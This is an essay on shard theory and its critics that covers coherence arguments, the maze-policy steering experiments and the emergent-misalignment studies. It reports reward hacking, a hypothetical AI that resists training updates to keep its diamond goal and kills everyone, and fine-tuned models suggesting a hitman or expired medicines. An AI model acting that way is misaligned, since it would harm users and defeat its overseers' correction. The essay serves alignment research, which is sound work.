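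According to the same appraisal, the theory is an incomplete account of human learning. A man may reach for a carton of juice without thinking, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and put it back. Such conscious control draws on knowledge from many parts of his life, so it is less tied to one context than a conditioned habit. People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them. A girl can come to admire astronauts without ever being rewarded for anything related to space. Pope and Turner could answer that her parents' approval rewarded her interest, or that her existing shards took up what she had learned by prediction. Either answer might be true, but both make the link between a value and its reinforcement events longer and harder to check.

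### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that Pope and Turner leave too little to genes. In *The heritability of human values* (2022) he objects above all to the assumption that the cortex starts out mostly random, which he regards as close to the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in some population that goes with genetic differences:

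heritability = variance due to genes / total variance

Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49 per cent across 17,804 traits. Political values are about 40 per cent heritable, and studies have also found genetic influence on religious belief, moral attitudes and tastes in food. Growing up in the same family usually makes little difference. Miller adds that heritability often rises with age, as with intelligence, where it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. He argues that heritability ought to fall with age if genes only set up a few simple reward circuits before birth and experience did the rest.

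Pope replied that he had expected genes to account for about half of the variation in values anyway. Shard theory concerns how genes exert their influence, and they could do so through reward circuits, which can differ from person to person. Suppose, in the juice example, that a second baby has genes that make sugar only half as rewarding, so that R is 0.5. Both babies start with a 0.50 chance of grabbing the juice. After two grabs, the chance is 0.82 for the first baby and 0.71 for the second. A twin study would find that liking for juice is heritable, even though neither baby has a gene specifically for liking juice.

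Pope gives a similar answer about age. A new reinforcement learning agent acts at random, and its behaviour increasingly reflects its reward function as training goes on. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on the brain, adds in the discussion of Miller's essay that inborn rewards also change during life, as sex drive does at puberty. He also points out that learning from scratch is compatible with much inborn structure. Engineers often design an image-recognition network so that nearby pixels are connected in ways that distant ones are not, but the network still has to learn what cats look like.

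Miller was not persuaded by the argument that genes can't build a fear of death, which he calls a failure of imagination. Nobody can explain in detail how genes build a hand or an immune system either. In his view, evolution can produce the fear without genes locating the neurons that represent death in an adult brain, as long as genes that make animals more cautious spread. Turner agrees that evolution made people avoid many of the things that kill them. He claims only that genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active exactly when a person thinks about death.

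Miller's figures refute the view that upbringing determines nearly everything, but Pope and Turner don't hold that view. Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences, and a gene that changes a reward circuit can produce the same figure as one that wires in a preference directly. For the same reason, the figures don't support shard theory. Pope says only that the theory probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Because it is compatible with almost any less extreme result, such a result is only weak evidence for it. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to find out how particular genes affect particular values, such as whether a gene associated with generosity works by making other people's smiles more rewarding.

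### How precise and how new the theory is

Shard theory began without a mathematical definition of a shard. At the end of 2022, still no procedure could take a complete description of a brain or a network and list its shards. One early reader who liked the theory asked how many neurons a shard contains and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another, but nobody had an answer.

Without such a definition, people may invent a shard for every piece of behaviour. Turner insists that they can't, because a shard has to match a history of reinforcement. If a child who had never tasted anything sweet went to great lengths to get juice, that would be evidence against the theory. But the history only has to contain "similar" events, and the theory has no measure of similarity. In the calculation above, raising the carry-over from none to half raised the prediction for the bath from 0.50 to 0.68.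 Anyone who can choose the carry-over after watching the baby can explain most of what she does.

Critics have also asked how much of the theory is new. One commenter called it mostly an attractive name for Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which a large learning system acquires knowledge and skills while a smaller inborn system steers it. Turner agreed that he and Pope had taken an enormous amount from Byrnes. He sees their contribution as explaining how shards interact, how they produce biases, and how the same ideas might apply to AI.

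Another reader noticed that shard theory resembles the idea of constructed preferences in behavioural economics. On this view, people often have no settled preference until someone asks them to choose, and then they construct one from considerations whose weight depends on the circumstances. A man might value his free time highly when a colleague asks him to work on Saturday, and hardly at all when he sees the overtime rate. Turner replied that the economist's account mainly helps work out what is good for people whose choices vary. Shard theory is meant to predict which circuits form, and so could explain why the choices vary. The distinction is fair, but this added explanation is the part for which Pope and Turner have the least evidence.

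### The research programme since 2022

Shard theory was always meant to explain more than babies. David Udell's August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, describes a research programme to explain how any reinforcement learning agent's rewards relate to the values it learns. Turner later wrote that he burned out before getting past the introductory material. He was tired of people who did not seem to him to understand the theory telling him that everyone already knew it, or that someone had invented it long ago. He also wanted evidence that real systems form several shards that depend on the situation, and he turned from theory to experiments on trained networks.

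Turner has since changed his view of reward because of language models. In 2022 he argued, among other things, that an agent would form other values long before it learned what reward was, so reward would be unlikely to become its main concern. This may be true of children, who love their friends years before they hear about dopamine. A language model, however, learns about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has withdrawn the argument and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did before. A model's early knowledge might let developers reinforce a concern for human welfare, but they could equally reinforce a concern for reward by accident.

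Turner still rejects the common claim that language models have already proved him wrong. By 2025 they were often cheating on their tasks, for example by writing programs that only returned the answers a test expected. People call this reward hacking, but Turner thinks it shows only that the models found solutions their developers had not intended. A student may copy her homework because she wants a good mark or just because she wants to be finished. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that tried to lead a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner has said he would change his mind if a system, after ordinary reinforcement learning, took reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

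Researchers outside the programme have meanwhile built systems with a similar structure. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes simulated people whose values become active to different degrees in different situations. It takes ten basic values, such as security and achievement, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A context C, which includes the agent's surroundings and its memories, gives each value a level of activation. Together these levels make up a list of ten numbers, V, and the system models the probability of each action A given both:

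P(A | C, V)

An agent choosing a restaurant might have a high activation for pleasure and a low one for achievement, and the reverse when it is at work. This closely resembles Pope and Turner's account of how values operate once they exist. But the ten values come from Schwartz's list, whereas a shard has to come from the agent's own history of reward.

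## How several shards produce one decision

A child can't reach for the juice and run to her friend at the same moment, even if she has a shard for each. Pope and Turner use the term "bidding" to describe how she settles on one plan. As she considers a plan, her world model predicts where it will lead. An active juice-shard makes the plan more likely if the prediction includes juice, and may make it less likely if it doesn't. "Bidding" is a metaphor for the juice-shard firing in a way that, in the past, would have made plans that led to juice more likely.

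The brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, seems to select behaviour in a similar way. According to the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet, separate regions handle fleeing from predators, tracking prey and clinging to rocks. Each sends a signal whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and the state of its body. Another structure, the striatum, normally holds all these behaviours back and selects the one with the strongest signal. This supports the idea of competing influences, and one reader of Pope and Turner's essay took it as independent support for their theory. But choosing among a few behaviours is simpler than comparing the predicted results of plans, as the child must.

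Bidding alone doesn't easily explain how an argument can change what someone does. A man who has enjoyed pork all his life may give it up within a week of converting to a religion that forbids it. Some readers of shard theory therefore give the planner a larger role. In their version, it has to work out what would satisfy a person's shards as a group, and it can deliberately weaken some of them, as people do when they break a habit. It can also misjudge the shards, which may be how people adopt neat ideologies that serve few of their values.

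### A preference that changes with the room

Suppose a girl's juice-shard has a strength of 0.9 in the kitchen and her friendship-shard 0.3. In the playground the strengths are 0.2 and 0.8. (The rooms stand in for the different signals that reach these circuits in each place.) Let J(p) and F(p) be the amounts of juice and of friendship that she expects from a plan p, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest way to combine the bids in a context c is to add them, after multiplying each amount by the strength s of the relevant shard:

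score(p, c) = s_J(c) × J(p) + s_F(c) × F(p)

If one plan brings only juice and the other only time with her friend, the scores are simply the strengths.

| Context | Score for juice | Score for her friend | Chance of choosing juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Playground | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The last column uses the same exponential formula as the baby's choice between grabbing and not grabbing. If the planner instead always takes the higher-scoring plan, the girl always chooses juice in the kitchen and her friend in the playground.

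No utility function over outcomes alone fits both choices. The kitchen requires U(juice) > U(friend), and the playground requires the opposite. But a function that also takes the context into account fits them easily:

U(juice, kitchen) = 0.9 and U(friend, kitchen) = 0.3

U(juice, playground) = 0.2 and U(friend, playground) = 0.8

Suppose a trader deals in tickets that the girl can use on Saturday, some for a carton of juice and others for an afternoon with her friend. She starts with a friend ticket, pays ten cents in the kitchen to exchange it for a juice ticket, and pays another ten cents in the playground to change it back. She now has the same ticket and twenty cents less, and the trader can repeat this tomorrow. Her preferences within each room are not circular, unlike those of the traveller with the train, bus and car tickets. She loses money even though the utility function over outcomes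 and contexts correctly describes every exchange she makes.

She would lose nothing if she drank juice in the kitchen and played with her friend in the playground. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a similar case of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If it really cares about the day, it has no reason to change. The girl loses because her ticket buys the same Saturday wherever she exchanges it.

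### How strong the pressure towards coherence is

Coherence arguments start from losses like the girl's. Someone whose choices don't fit a single utility function can end up taking losses for no gain. According to these arguments, capable agents will therefore tend to become expected utility maximisers. Many people who worry about AI have also concluded that advanced systems will pursue fixed goals with great persistence.

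Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else. If even this creature counts as coherent, we can't infer from an AI's coherence that it will pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

Grace accepts the logic but thinks it misses how coherence affects real agents. An observer may be able to explain any behaviour as coherent, but what matters is whether the behaviour fits the agent's own preferences. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and still can't attend the morning classes. The program may have valued that exact sequence of purchases,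 but if it valued money and better memberships, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

An agent with conflicting preferences can be under pressure to change even when its behaviour looks settled. It is like a couple sitting in a parked car because they cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Their car is as still as that of a couple enjoying the view, but they will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

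This pressure can act on the agent itself, on the people or processes that build it, or through competition with more coherent rivals. In the first case, the agent has to notice the conflict, care about it and be able to do something about it. The girl, for example, might not connect her missing twenty cents with the rooms. Grace expects that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more effective at pursuing something like its original goals, but she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still inconsistent.

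### From separate influences to a common rule

Turner thinks that many agents with shards would come to behave like expected utility maximisers, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves. He imagines someone who cares about dogs and diamonds. If she daydreams about dogs at work, she does worse in life and ends up with fewer of both. A rule that stopped the daydreaming would serve both values, so both shards would push her towards adopting it.

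Turner adds that this is a fairly mild prediction. In a remark in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, he describes utility as a "measuring stick" that helps an agent coordinate its shards in certain situations, so the agent need not use one function everywhere. It would reject a rule if it could foresee a result that its present shards opposed, such as a universe filled half with tiny dog-like objects and half with tiny diamond-like ones. A sceptical commenter replied that the shards might foresee badly and settle on the wrong function. Competition might also force an AI to become more like a maximiser before it was ready, and a function that suited the AI perfectly could still be terrible for people.

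Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes another way values can become coherent, which he calls value systematization. An agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians, for example, may start with separate feelings about honesty, promises and cruelty, and come to see them all as matters of human welfare. The girl might decide that juice and friendship are both kinds of enjoyment. She would then choose whichever ticket she expected to enjoy more, and the trader could no longer profit from her walk to the playground.

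Under Turner's common rule, the girl would still value juice and friendship separately, but under Ngo's account, the broader value may replace both and can lead to choices that neither would have supported. For example, a person who keeps promises only because doing so promotes welfare will break one when breaking it promotes welfare more. Systematization may therefore remove a conflict by changing what the agent values.

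In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous DragonGod doubts that either process leads to a single maximiser, partly because humans and other animals don't behave like one. DragonGod also asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into expected utility maximisers with a simple goal. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would lose much of what they care about, and an AI with many values might refuse for the same reason. DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation. The pill is also a fair test only of a simple goal, since people would have less reason to refuse a utility function that kept all their values.

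Commenters also objected that an agent, like a human engineer, might build a maximiser even if it would never turn itself into one. DragonGod answered that people don't know how to design a capable maximiser and can only find intelligent systems by training. But an engineer could put a trained model inside a program that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. That might be inefficient and unwise, but DragonGod's argument gives no reason to think it's impossible.

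Other critics deny that we can learn much about a system's coherence from the fact that it has shards, because influences that are active at different times can add up to coherent behaviour. If the girl loses money to the trader often enough, experience may strengthen a habit of asking, whenever anyone offers her an exchange, whether she will want to reverse it later. That habit is itself a context-dependent influence, and it could stop her losing money without changing her other two shards. So researchers can't conclude that a system is incoherent just because it has shards. They would have to measure its choices, as some have done with language models.

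One commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that agents will tend to remove the conflicts they notice among the things they care about most, without becoming maximisers in every situation. This seems the most reasonable thing to expect of a human-like mind, since removing a conflict takes effort and many conflicts do very little harm.

### Committees that nobody can exploit

An agent can also avoid the trader's charges without having a single utility function. In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a two-member committee that orders pizza. One member prefers pepperoni to no pepperoni, the other prefers mushrooms to no mushrooms, and either can veto a change. The committee will exchange plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both. But one member would veto any swap of pepperoni for mushrooms, and the other would veto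 the reverse, so no trader can charge the committee for going back and forth.

The committee isn't indifferent between the toppings. Someone who was indifferent would exchange mushrooms for pepperoni if a trader added a small coin, but here the member who likes mushrooms would veto the deal. Economists call such preferences incomplete. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any consistent preferences of this kind, as long as each member has a utility function and accepts only changes that don't lower it:

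change from A to B if U₁(B) ≥ U₁(A), U₂(B) ≥ U₂(A), and so on for every member

With two members, each pizza is a point on a graph with one member's preference on each axis, and the committee moves only up, to the right, or both. More complicated preferences may need more members.

The same approach can represent preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. She can't get directly from one to the other, so she never has to choose between them. His real example is financial markets, whose choices depend on how wealth has moved among traders, even when prices end up the same.

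Shards differ somewhat from the members of such a committee. The pizza committee's members each have a veto and want the same things in every context, whereas the girl's friendship-shard weakens in the kitchen, where a stronger shard can outbid it. If each shard always had a veto over her Saturday ticket, she would keep whichever ticket she had and save her twenty cents, but she would also keep it when she could get a little more juice for almost no loss of friendship.

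Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable a committee is. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author credit Soares with persuading him that a committee's members have a reason to sign contracts. In the post's example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and get random offers to swap its topping. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they rank the toppings in between differently.

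| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes stay with mushroom when they might have reached pepperoni by way of anchovy. In the contract, each gives up the veto that blocks this route. To make this fair, they use random numbers to decide how often each concession applies, so that anchovy turns up as often as before.

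Suppose that without the contract David and John would get mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent. With it, mushroom falls to 20 per cent and pepperoni rises to 50. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. They now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single utility maximiser could.

The essay acknowledges several gaps in the argument. The friends ignore the future when they accept or refuse a topping but think ahead when they sign the contract. If they disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find terms that suit them both. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose work on incomplete preferences prompted the essay, objected that it considers only agents that compare each offer with what they have now. An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid the loss without completing them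 by following another rule, such as never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down.

Part of the disagreement is about what to expect of a capable system. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares expects a market of sufficiently competent traders to take every certain gain. Wentworth expects only that nobody can repeatedly take money from it, and thinks the stronger property is much rarer. The contract gives a good reason to expect the stronger property when the members can foresee their losses and make binding agreements. A baby's shards can't do either, because the baby can't yet think about her own future choices. A reflective adult can make a resolution on behalf of all her shards, though she may not keep it.

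### Which shards survive reflection

Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* follows a set of shards until they reach such a settlement. In its story, fairly ordinary training gives an AI a lasting concern for diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values. The story counts as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even though it kills everyone in the process.

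The AI first learns about the world by predicting data and imitating people, and acquires a concept of diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Later it plays chess and solves mazes, always with a diamond at the end. The trainers also offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. The reward strengthens the parts of the diamond-shard that push for more diamonds.

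Eventually the AI understands how training changes it. It predicts that weakening its concern for diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids updates that would do this or returns to an earlier copy of itself. By now it also has shards for power, reward and games, and a weaker one for human approval. Some of the influences on its decisions still conflict. For example, it may stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere, when it could have collected the hundred first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. It removes such conflicts by adopting a single stable utility function that serves its main shards better than before, which Turner calls a values handshake.

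In December 2022 Turner added that he was not trying to describe an AI that maximised only diamonds, which he considers extremely hard to produce. The final utility function could also include games and power.

Soares answered that the plan would fail well before the handshake. He argued that an AI trained only on diamonds would never learn to think, and that in environments that required thought, reward would strengthen many other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might also learn to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than having more of them exist.

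Soares's most important objection concerns reflection. Many people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one might still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency in herself could decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about those in front of her. People also don't always side with their strongest feeling. A man may greatly enjoy mocking his opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection. Soares sees no reason to think that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds. Even if it did, he argues, researchers would not learn from this how to aim a powerful mind reliably at a chosen target.

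Turner replied that an AI choosing its future values would judge the options by its present ones. If the diamond-shard is strong then, it will weigh against any utility function that leads to no diamonds. Other values may survive too, which Turner doesn't mind. He suggested that enjoyment of mockery is vulnerable because it directly opposes other things people value, such as kindness. Diamonds and staples merely compete for materials, so an AI that wanted both could make each from the materials that suited that product best. He agreed that the process could go wrong and that it needed a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

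Other readers thought a shard's role in planning would matter more than its strength. One predicted that an urge to do science or seek power would have an advantage because it is closely tied to the planning used in reflection. The planner would treat an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight as a quirk to work around. If this is right, a shard of kindness active only in conversation might have little influence when an AI considers its own design. Another reader suggested training the AI to reflect and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That would make the diamond-shard active during reflection, though the trainers would still have to make sure the AI meant what it concluded.

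Turner makes a good case that an agent won't knowingly give up what it most strongly values. But this helps only if the diamond shard is strong, is active when the agent reflects, and still refers to diamonds once the agent understands the world better. Most of Soares's objections are about these conditions, and neither he nor Turner has an experiment that shows whether they hold.

### Why a list of shards is not enough

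An observer who knew all of the girl's shards still could not predict what she will do without knowing how her planner combines their bids. Suppose she can also share a carton of juice with her friend. She expects this plan to bring 0.8 of the juice and 0.9 of the friendship, so neither shard ranks it first. If the planner adds the bids, sharing scores 0.99 in the kitchen and 0.88 in the playground, more than either of the other plans. If it follows the strongest single bid, as the lamprey's striatum does, she still drinks alone in the kitchen and plays without juice in the playground. If each shard can veto a change, she carries on with whatever she is already doing.

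| How the planner combines the bids | In the kitchen | In the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | Shares the juice | Shares the juice |
| Follows the strongest single bid | Has juice alone | Sees her friend, without juice |
| Changes plan only if neither shard loses | Continues as before | Continues as before |

The shards and their strengths are the same in every row. If the planner adds the bids, her preference no longer reverses between the rooms, and once she has a ticket for sharing, the trader can't sell her anything else.

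A small change in a shard's strength can also change the decision. In the comments on another of Turner's essays, rpglover64 doubts that an agent's behaviour will change smoothly as its shards do. With a slightly stronger candy-shard, the agent might suddenly find it attractive to kill everyone and take their candy. In the original choice between two plans, raising the juice-shard's strength in the playground from 0.2 to 0.79 doesn't change which plan scores higher, but at 0.81 the girl leaves her friend for the juice.

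The same uncertainty applies to an AI with a shard of kindness. Suppose it also has a much stronger shard for finishing its task, and it considers a plan that would greatly advance the task but hurt someone a little. If the AI sums the shards' bids, it may go ahead with the plan. If the kindness shard can veto plans, the AI rejects this one, but it might also reject a plan that would rescue a hundred people and hurt one person a little.

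## Whether learned values in AI systems are separate or connected

Developers who try to strengthen an AI's shard for kindness without changing its shard for finishing tasks are assuming that the values inside a trained network are separate. If the values are connected, changing one will change many others.

Suppose developers train a model to behave worse in one respect, such as the safety of the code it writes. They then measure its behaviour in other respects, such as honesty or concern for users. Write Δⱼ for the change in another respect j, with negative numbers for worse behaviour. The two views predict:

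Separate: Δⱼ ≈ 0 for almost every j

Connected: Δⱼ < 0 for many j

Pope and Turner's definition of a shard is compatible with both predictions, since shards that share a world model could also share other machinery. But they give each shard its own history of reward, which makes the first prediction more natural. The second would help developers who want a model to have many good qualities but can train only a few of them directly. It would also mean that a single bad lesson could damage many of those qualities.

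### The maze experiments

When Turner moved from theory to experiments, he supervised *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to solve mazes. During training, the network received a reward of 10 whenever it reached a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner led to much the same place. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner.

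Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent of them. A statistical model using three distances was right in 82.4 per cent, so the agent's choice depended partly on the maze. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which ought not to matter to an agent that has to walk round the walls. Mini and colleagues inferred that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as Pope and Turner say that seeing a child drown activates the wish to help.

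The evidence for this last step is fairly thin. Without the straight-line distance, the statistical model was still right in 81.7 per cent of mazes. Across thirteen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the estimated effect of that distance was zero in three and reversed in one. The distance between the cheese and the corner was a much better predictor.

The researchers then examined the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a picture of the maze. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids called channels. In eleven of the channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from a different maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40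 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with something else that affects the route.

In a simpler test, they raised just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in channel 55, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze. They scored this by the average probability of each correct step on the direct path to a target square, using the geometric mean:

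score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of thirteen by thirteen squares with no cheese present, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These scores are per step, so for a target ten steps away, 0.647 means only a 1.3 per cent chance of walking there without a wrong turn, and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

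The eleven channels could be a shard, or they could only record where the cheese is, as part of the network's picture of the maze, which a separate cheese-seeking tendency uses. Similarly, if someone altered a person's map of her kitchen, she would walk to the wrong cupboard for juice, but we would not say that her liking for juice had changed.

The same doubt applies to the experiment that bears most directly on whether the two tendencies are separate. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with cheese in the maze, subtracted the activations without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made it largely ignore the cheese. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew it towards the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects, and neither disrupted the other. Turner describes this as a limited but substantial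 ability to mix and match the network's goals.

This appears to support the first prediction. The experiments give good evidence that one small network had two tendencies whose influence depended on the situation, but weaker evidence that anyone could adjust the strength of one without affecting the other. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and an agent that can't see cheese would be expected to go to the corner anyway. The controls also worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the network's tendency to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not weaken its tendency to go to the corner.

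### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiments on language models support the second prediction. *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reported in February 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write unsafe code also became unpleasant in conversations unrelated to code. *Nature* published an extended account the following January.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and replies. Each reply consisted only of code with a security hole, and neither the request nor the reply mentioned security. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another copy of GPT-4o score each answer for harm and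 coherence. The original model never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did so 20 per cent of the time. It told a user who had had enough of her husband to consider a hitman, and suggested that a bored user try the expired medicines in the cabinet. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent.

The researchers selected the eight questions themselves. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers was 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Even on the selected questions, four in five of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers did not count as misaligned. So the damage spread widely, but it did not make the model consistently misaligned.

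Betley and colleagues compared ten training runs on insecure code with six runs on each of three controls. The first control used secure code, the second trained the model to comply with harmful requests (jailbreaking), and the third used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it openly, for example to teach a class about security. None of the controls produced similar misalignment. Since the third contained the same code, the researchers suggested that the misalignment spreads because of the intent the replies seem to express. A programmer who secretly puts a security flaw in a stranger's software is probably a bad person, unlike one who writes the same flaw for a lesson.

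The jailbreaking control also shows a limit to the connection. Jailbroken models complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models became hostile but usually still refused plainly harmful requests. Developers count both refusal and goodwill towards users as alignment, but training changed each largely without changing the other.

Later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The effect isn't specific to code, since bad medical advice and reckless tips on extreme sports also produce it. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and trained a second model on the results without the instruction. The lists often included numbers such as 666. The effect also doesn't depend on the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B,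 a raw model that had learned only to predict text, also gave misaligned answers after training on insecure code, at a higher rate than the assistant version in the same test. The researchers advise caution about those rates because some answers were hard to classify, such as web code that displayed the message "join my cult". But if the result holds, at least part of the connection must come from the text people have written.

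### A shared direction in different models

Betley and colleagues thought that a single internal feature might drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, looked for it in smaller models whose insides anyone can inspect. (The Turner here is Edward Turner, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.)

The same group had already made the effect easier to study. Using new data sets of bad advice, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99 per cent of the time, up from 67 per cent, and they did so with models as small as half a billion parameters. They also showed how small a change is enough. Instead of adjusting all of a model's parameters W₀, developers often leave them fixed and train a small addition:

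W = W₀ + AB

In the smallest version, A is a single column of numbers and B is a single row, so the addition can only move the activations at that point along one line. One such addition was enough to cause broad misalignment.

To find the line inside the model, Soligo and colleagues averaged the activations during misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and subtracted the second from the first. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the result is a list of 5,120 numbers, which they call the misalignment vector. Adding it to the activations of a normal model produced misaligned answers. They could also remove it. If m is the vector, scaled to length 1, and h is the list of activations, then

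h′ = h − (h · m)m

takes out whatever part of h lies along m and keeps the rest. This restored mostly normal behaviour in misaligned models, including models trained on different bad advice from the one that had supplied the vector.

They also measured how similar the vectors from different models were, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and two random vectors of 5,120 numbers almost always have a cosine close to 0. Vectors from the models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports had cosines above 0.8. To see what this means for the two predictions, suppose that training on bad medical advice moves the activations one unit along the medical vector. The model's position along the sports vector would not change if the two vectors were at right angles, but at a cosine of 0.8 it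 changes by 0.8 of a unit, even though the training contained no sports.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the connection is not compulsory. They tried to train a model that would give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. Mixing the bad advice with good advice on other subjects didn't work, so they penalised any change in how the model answered questions on those subjects:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + β × KL

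The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities on other subjects have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, the model learned to be bad only at medicine. Developers can therefore train a model to change one value separately from others that would change with it in ordinary fine-tuning.

Soligo and colleagues report that training leads to general rather than narrow misalignment because the general version reduces the error more for a given size of change and is less harmed by small disturbances. A network that already represents something like a careless or malicious character can fit thousands of bad answers by moving towards that character, whereas it has to learn separately to give bad answers only about medicine. They admit that their measures have little theory behind them and that they have not used them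 to predict how a new model would generalise. The finding about narrow misalignment does not depend on these measures.

Nadaf gives the best evidence that such a character exists before the fine-tuning starts. Nadaf ran the same reply through an ordinary 14-billion-parameter assistant twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would. When Nadaf blocked the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without the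 fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

But in this experiment, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, as if it could learn to give reckless medical advice only by becoming a reckless speaker in general. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues shows that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, though that solution may be harder to find.

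Nadaf worked alone with a single model, and one result fits poorly with the original account. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. If models generalize from the apparent intent behind the code, the second range should be lower. The first training step's effect on the probability of misaligned answers did differ between the two groups in the expected direction, but the difference was small.

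### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

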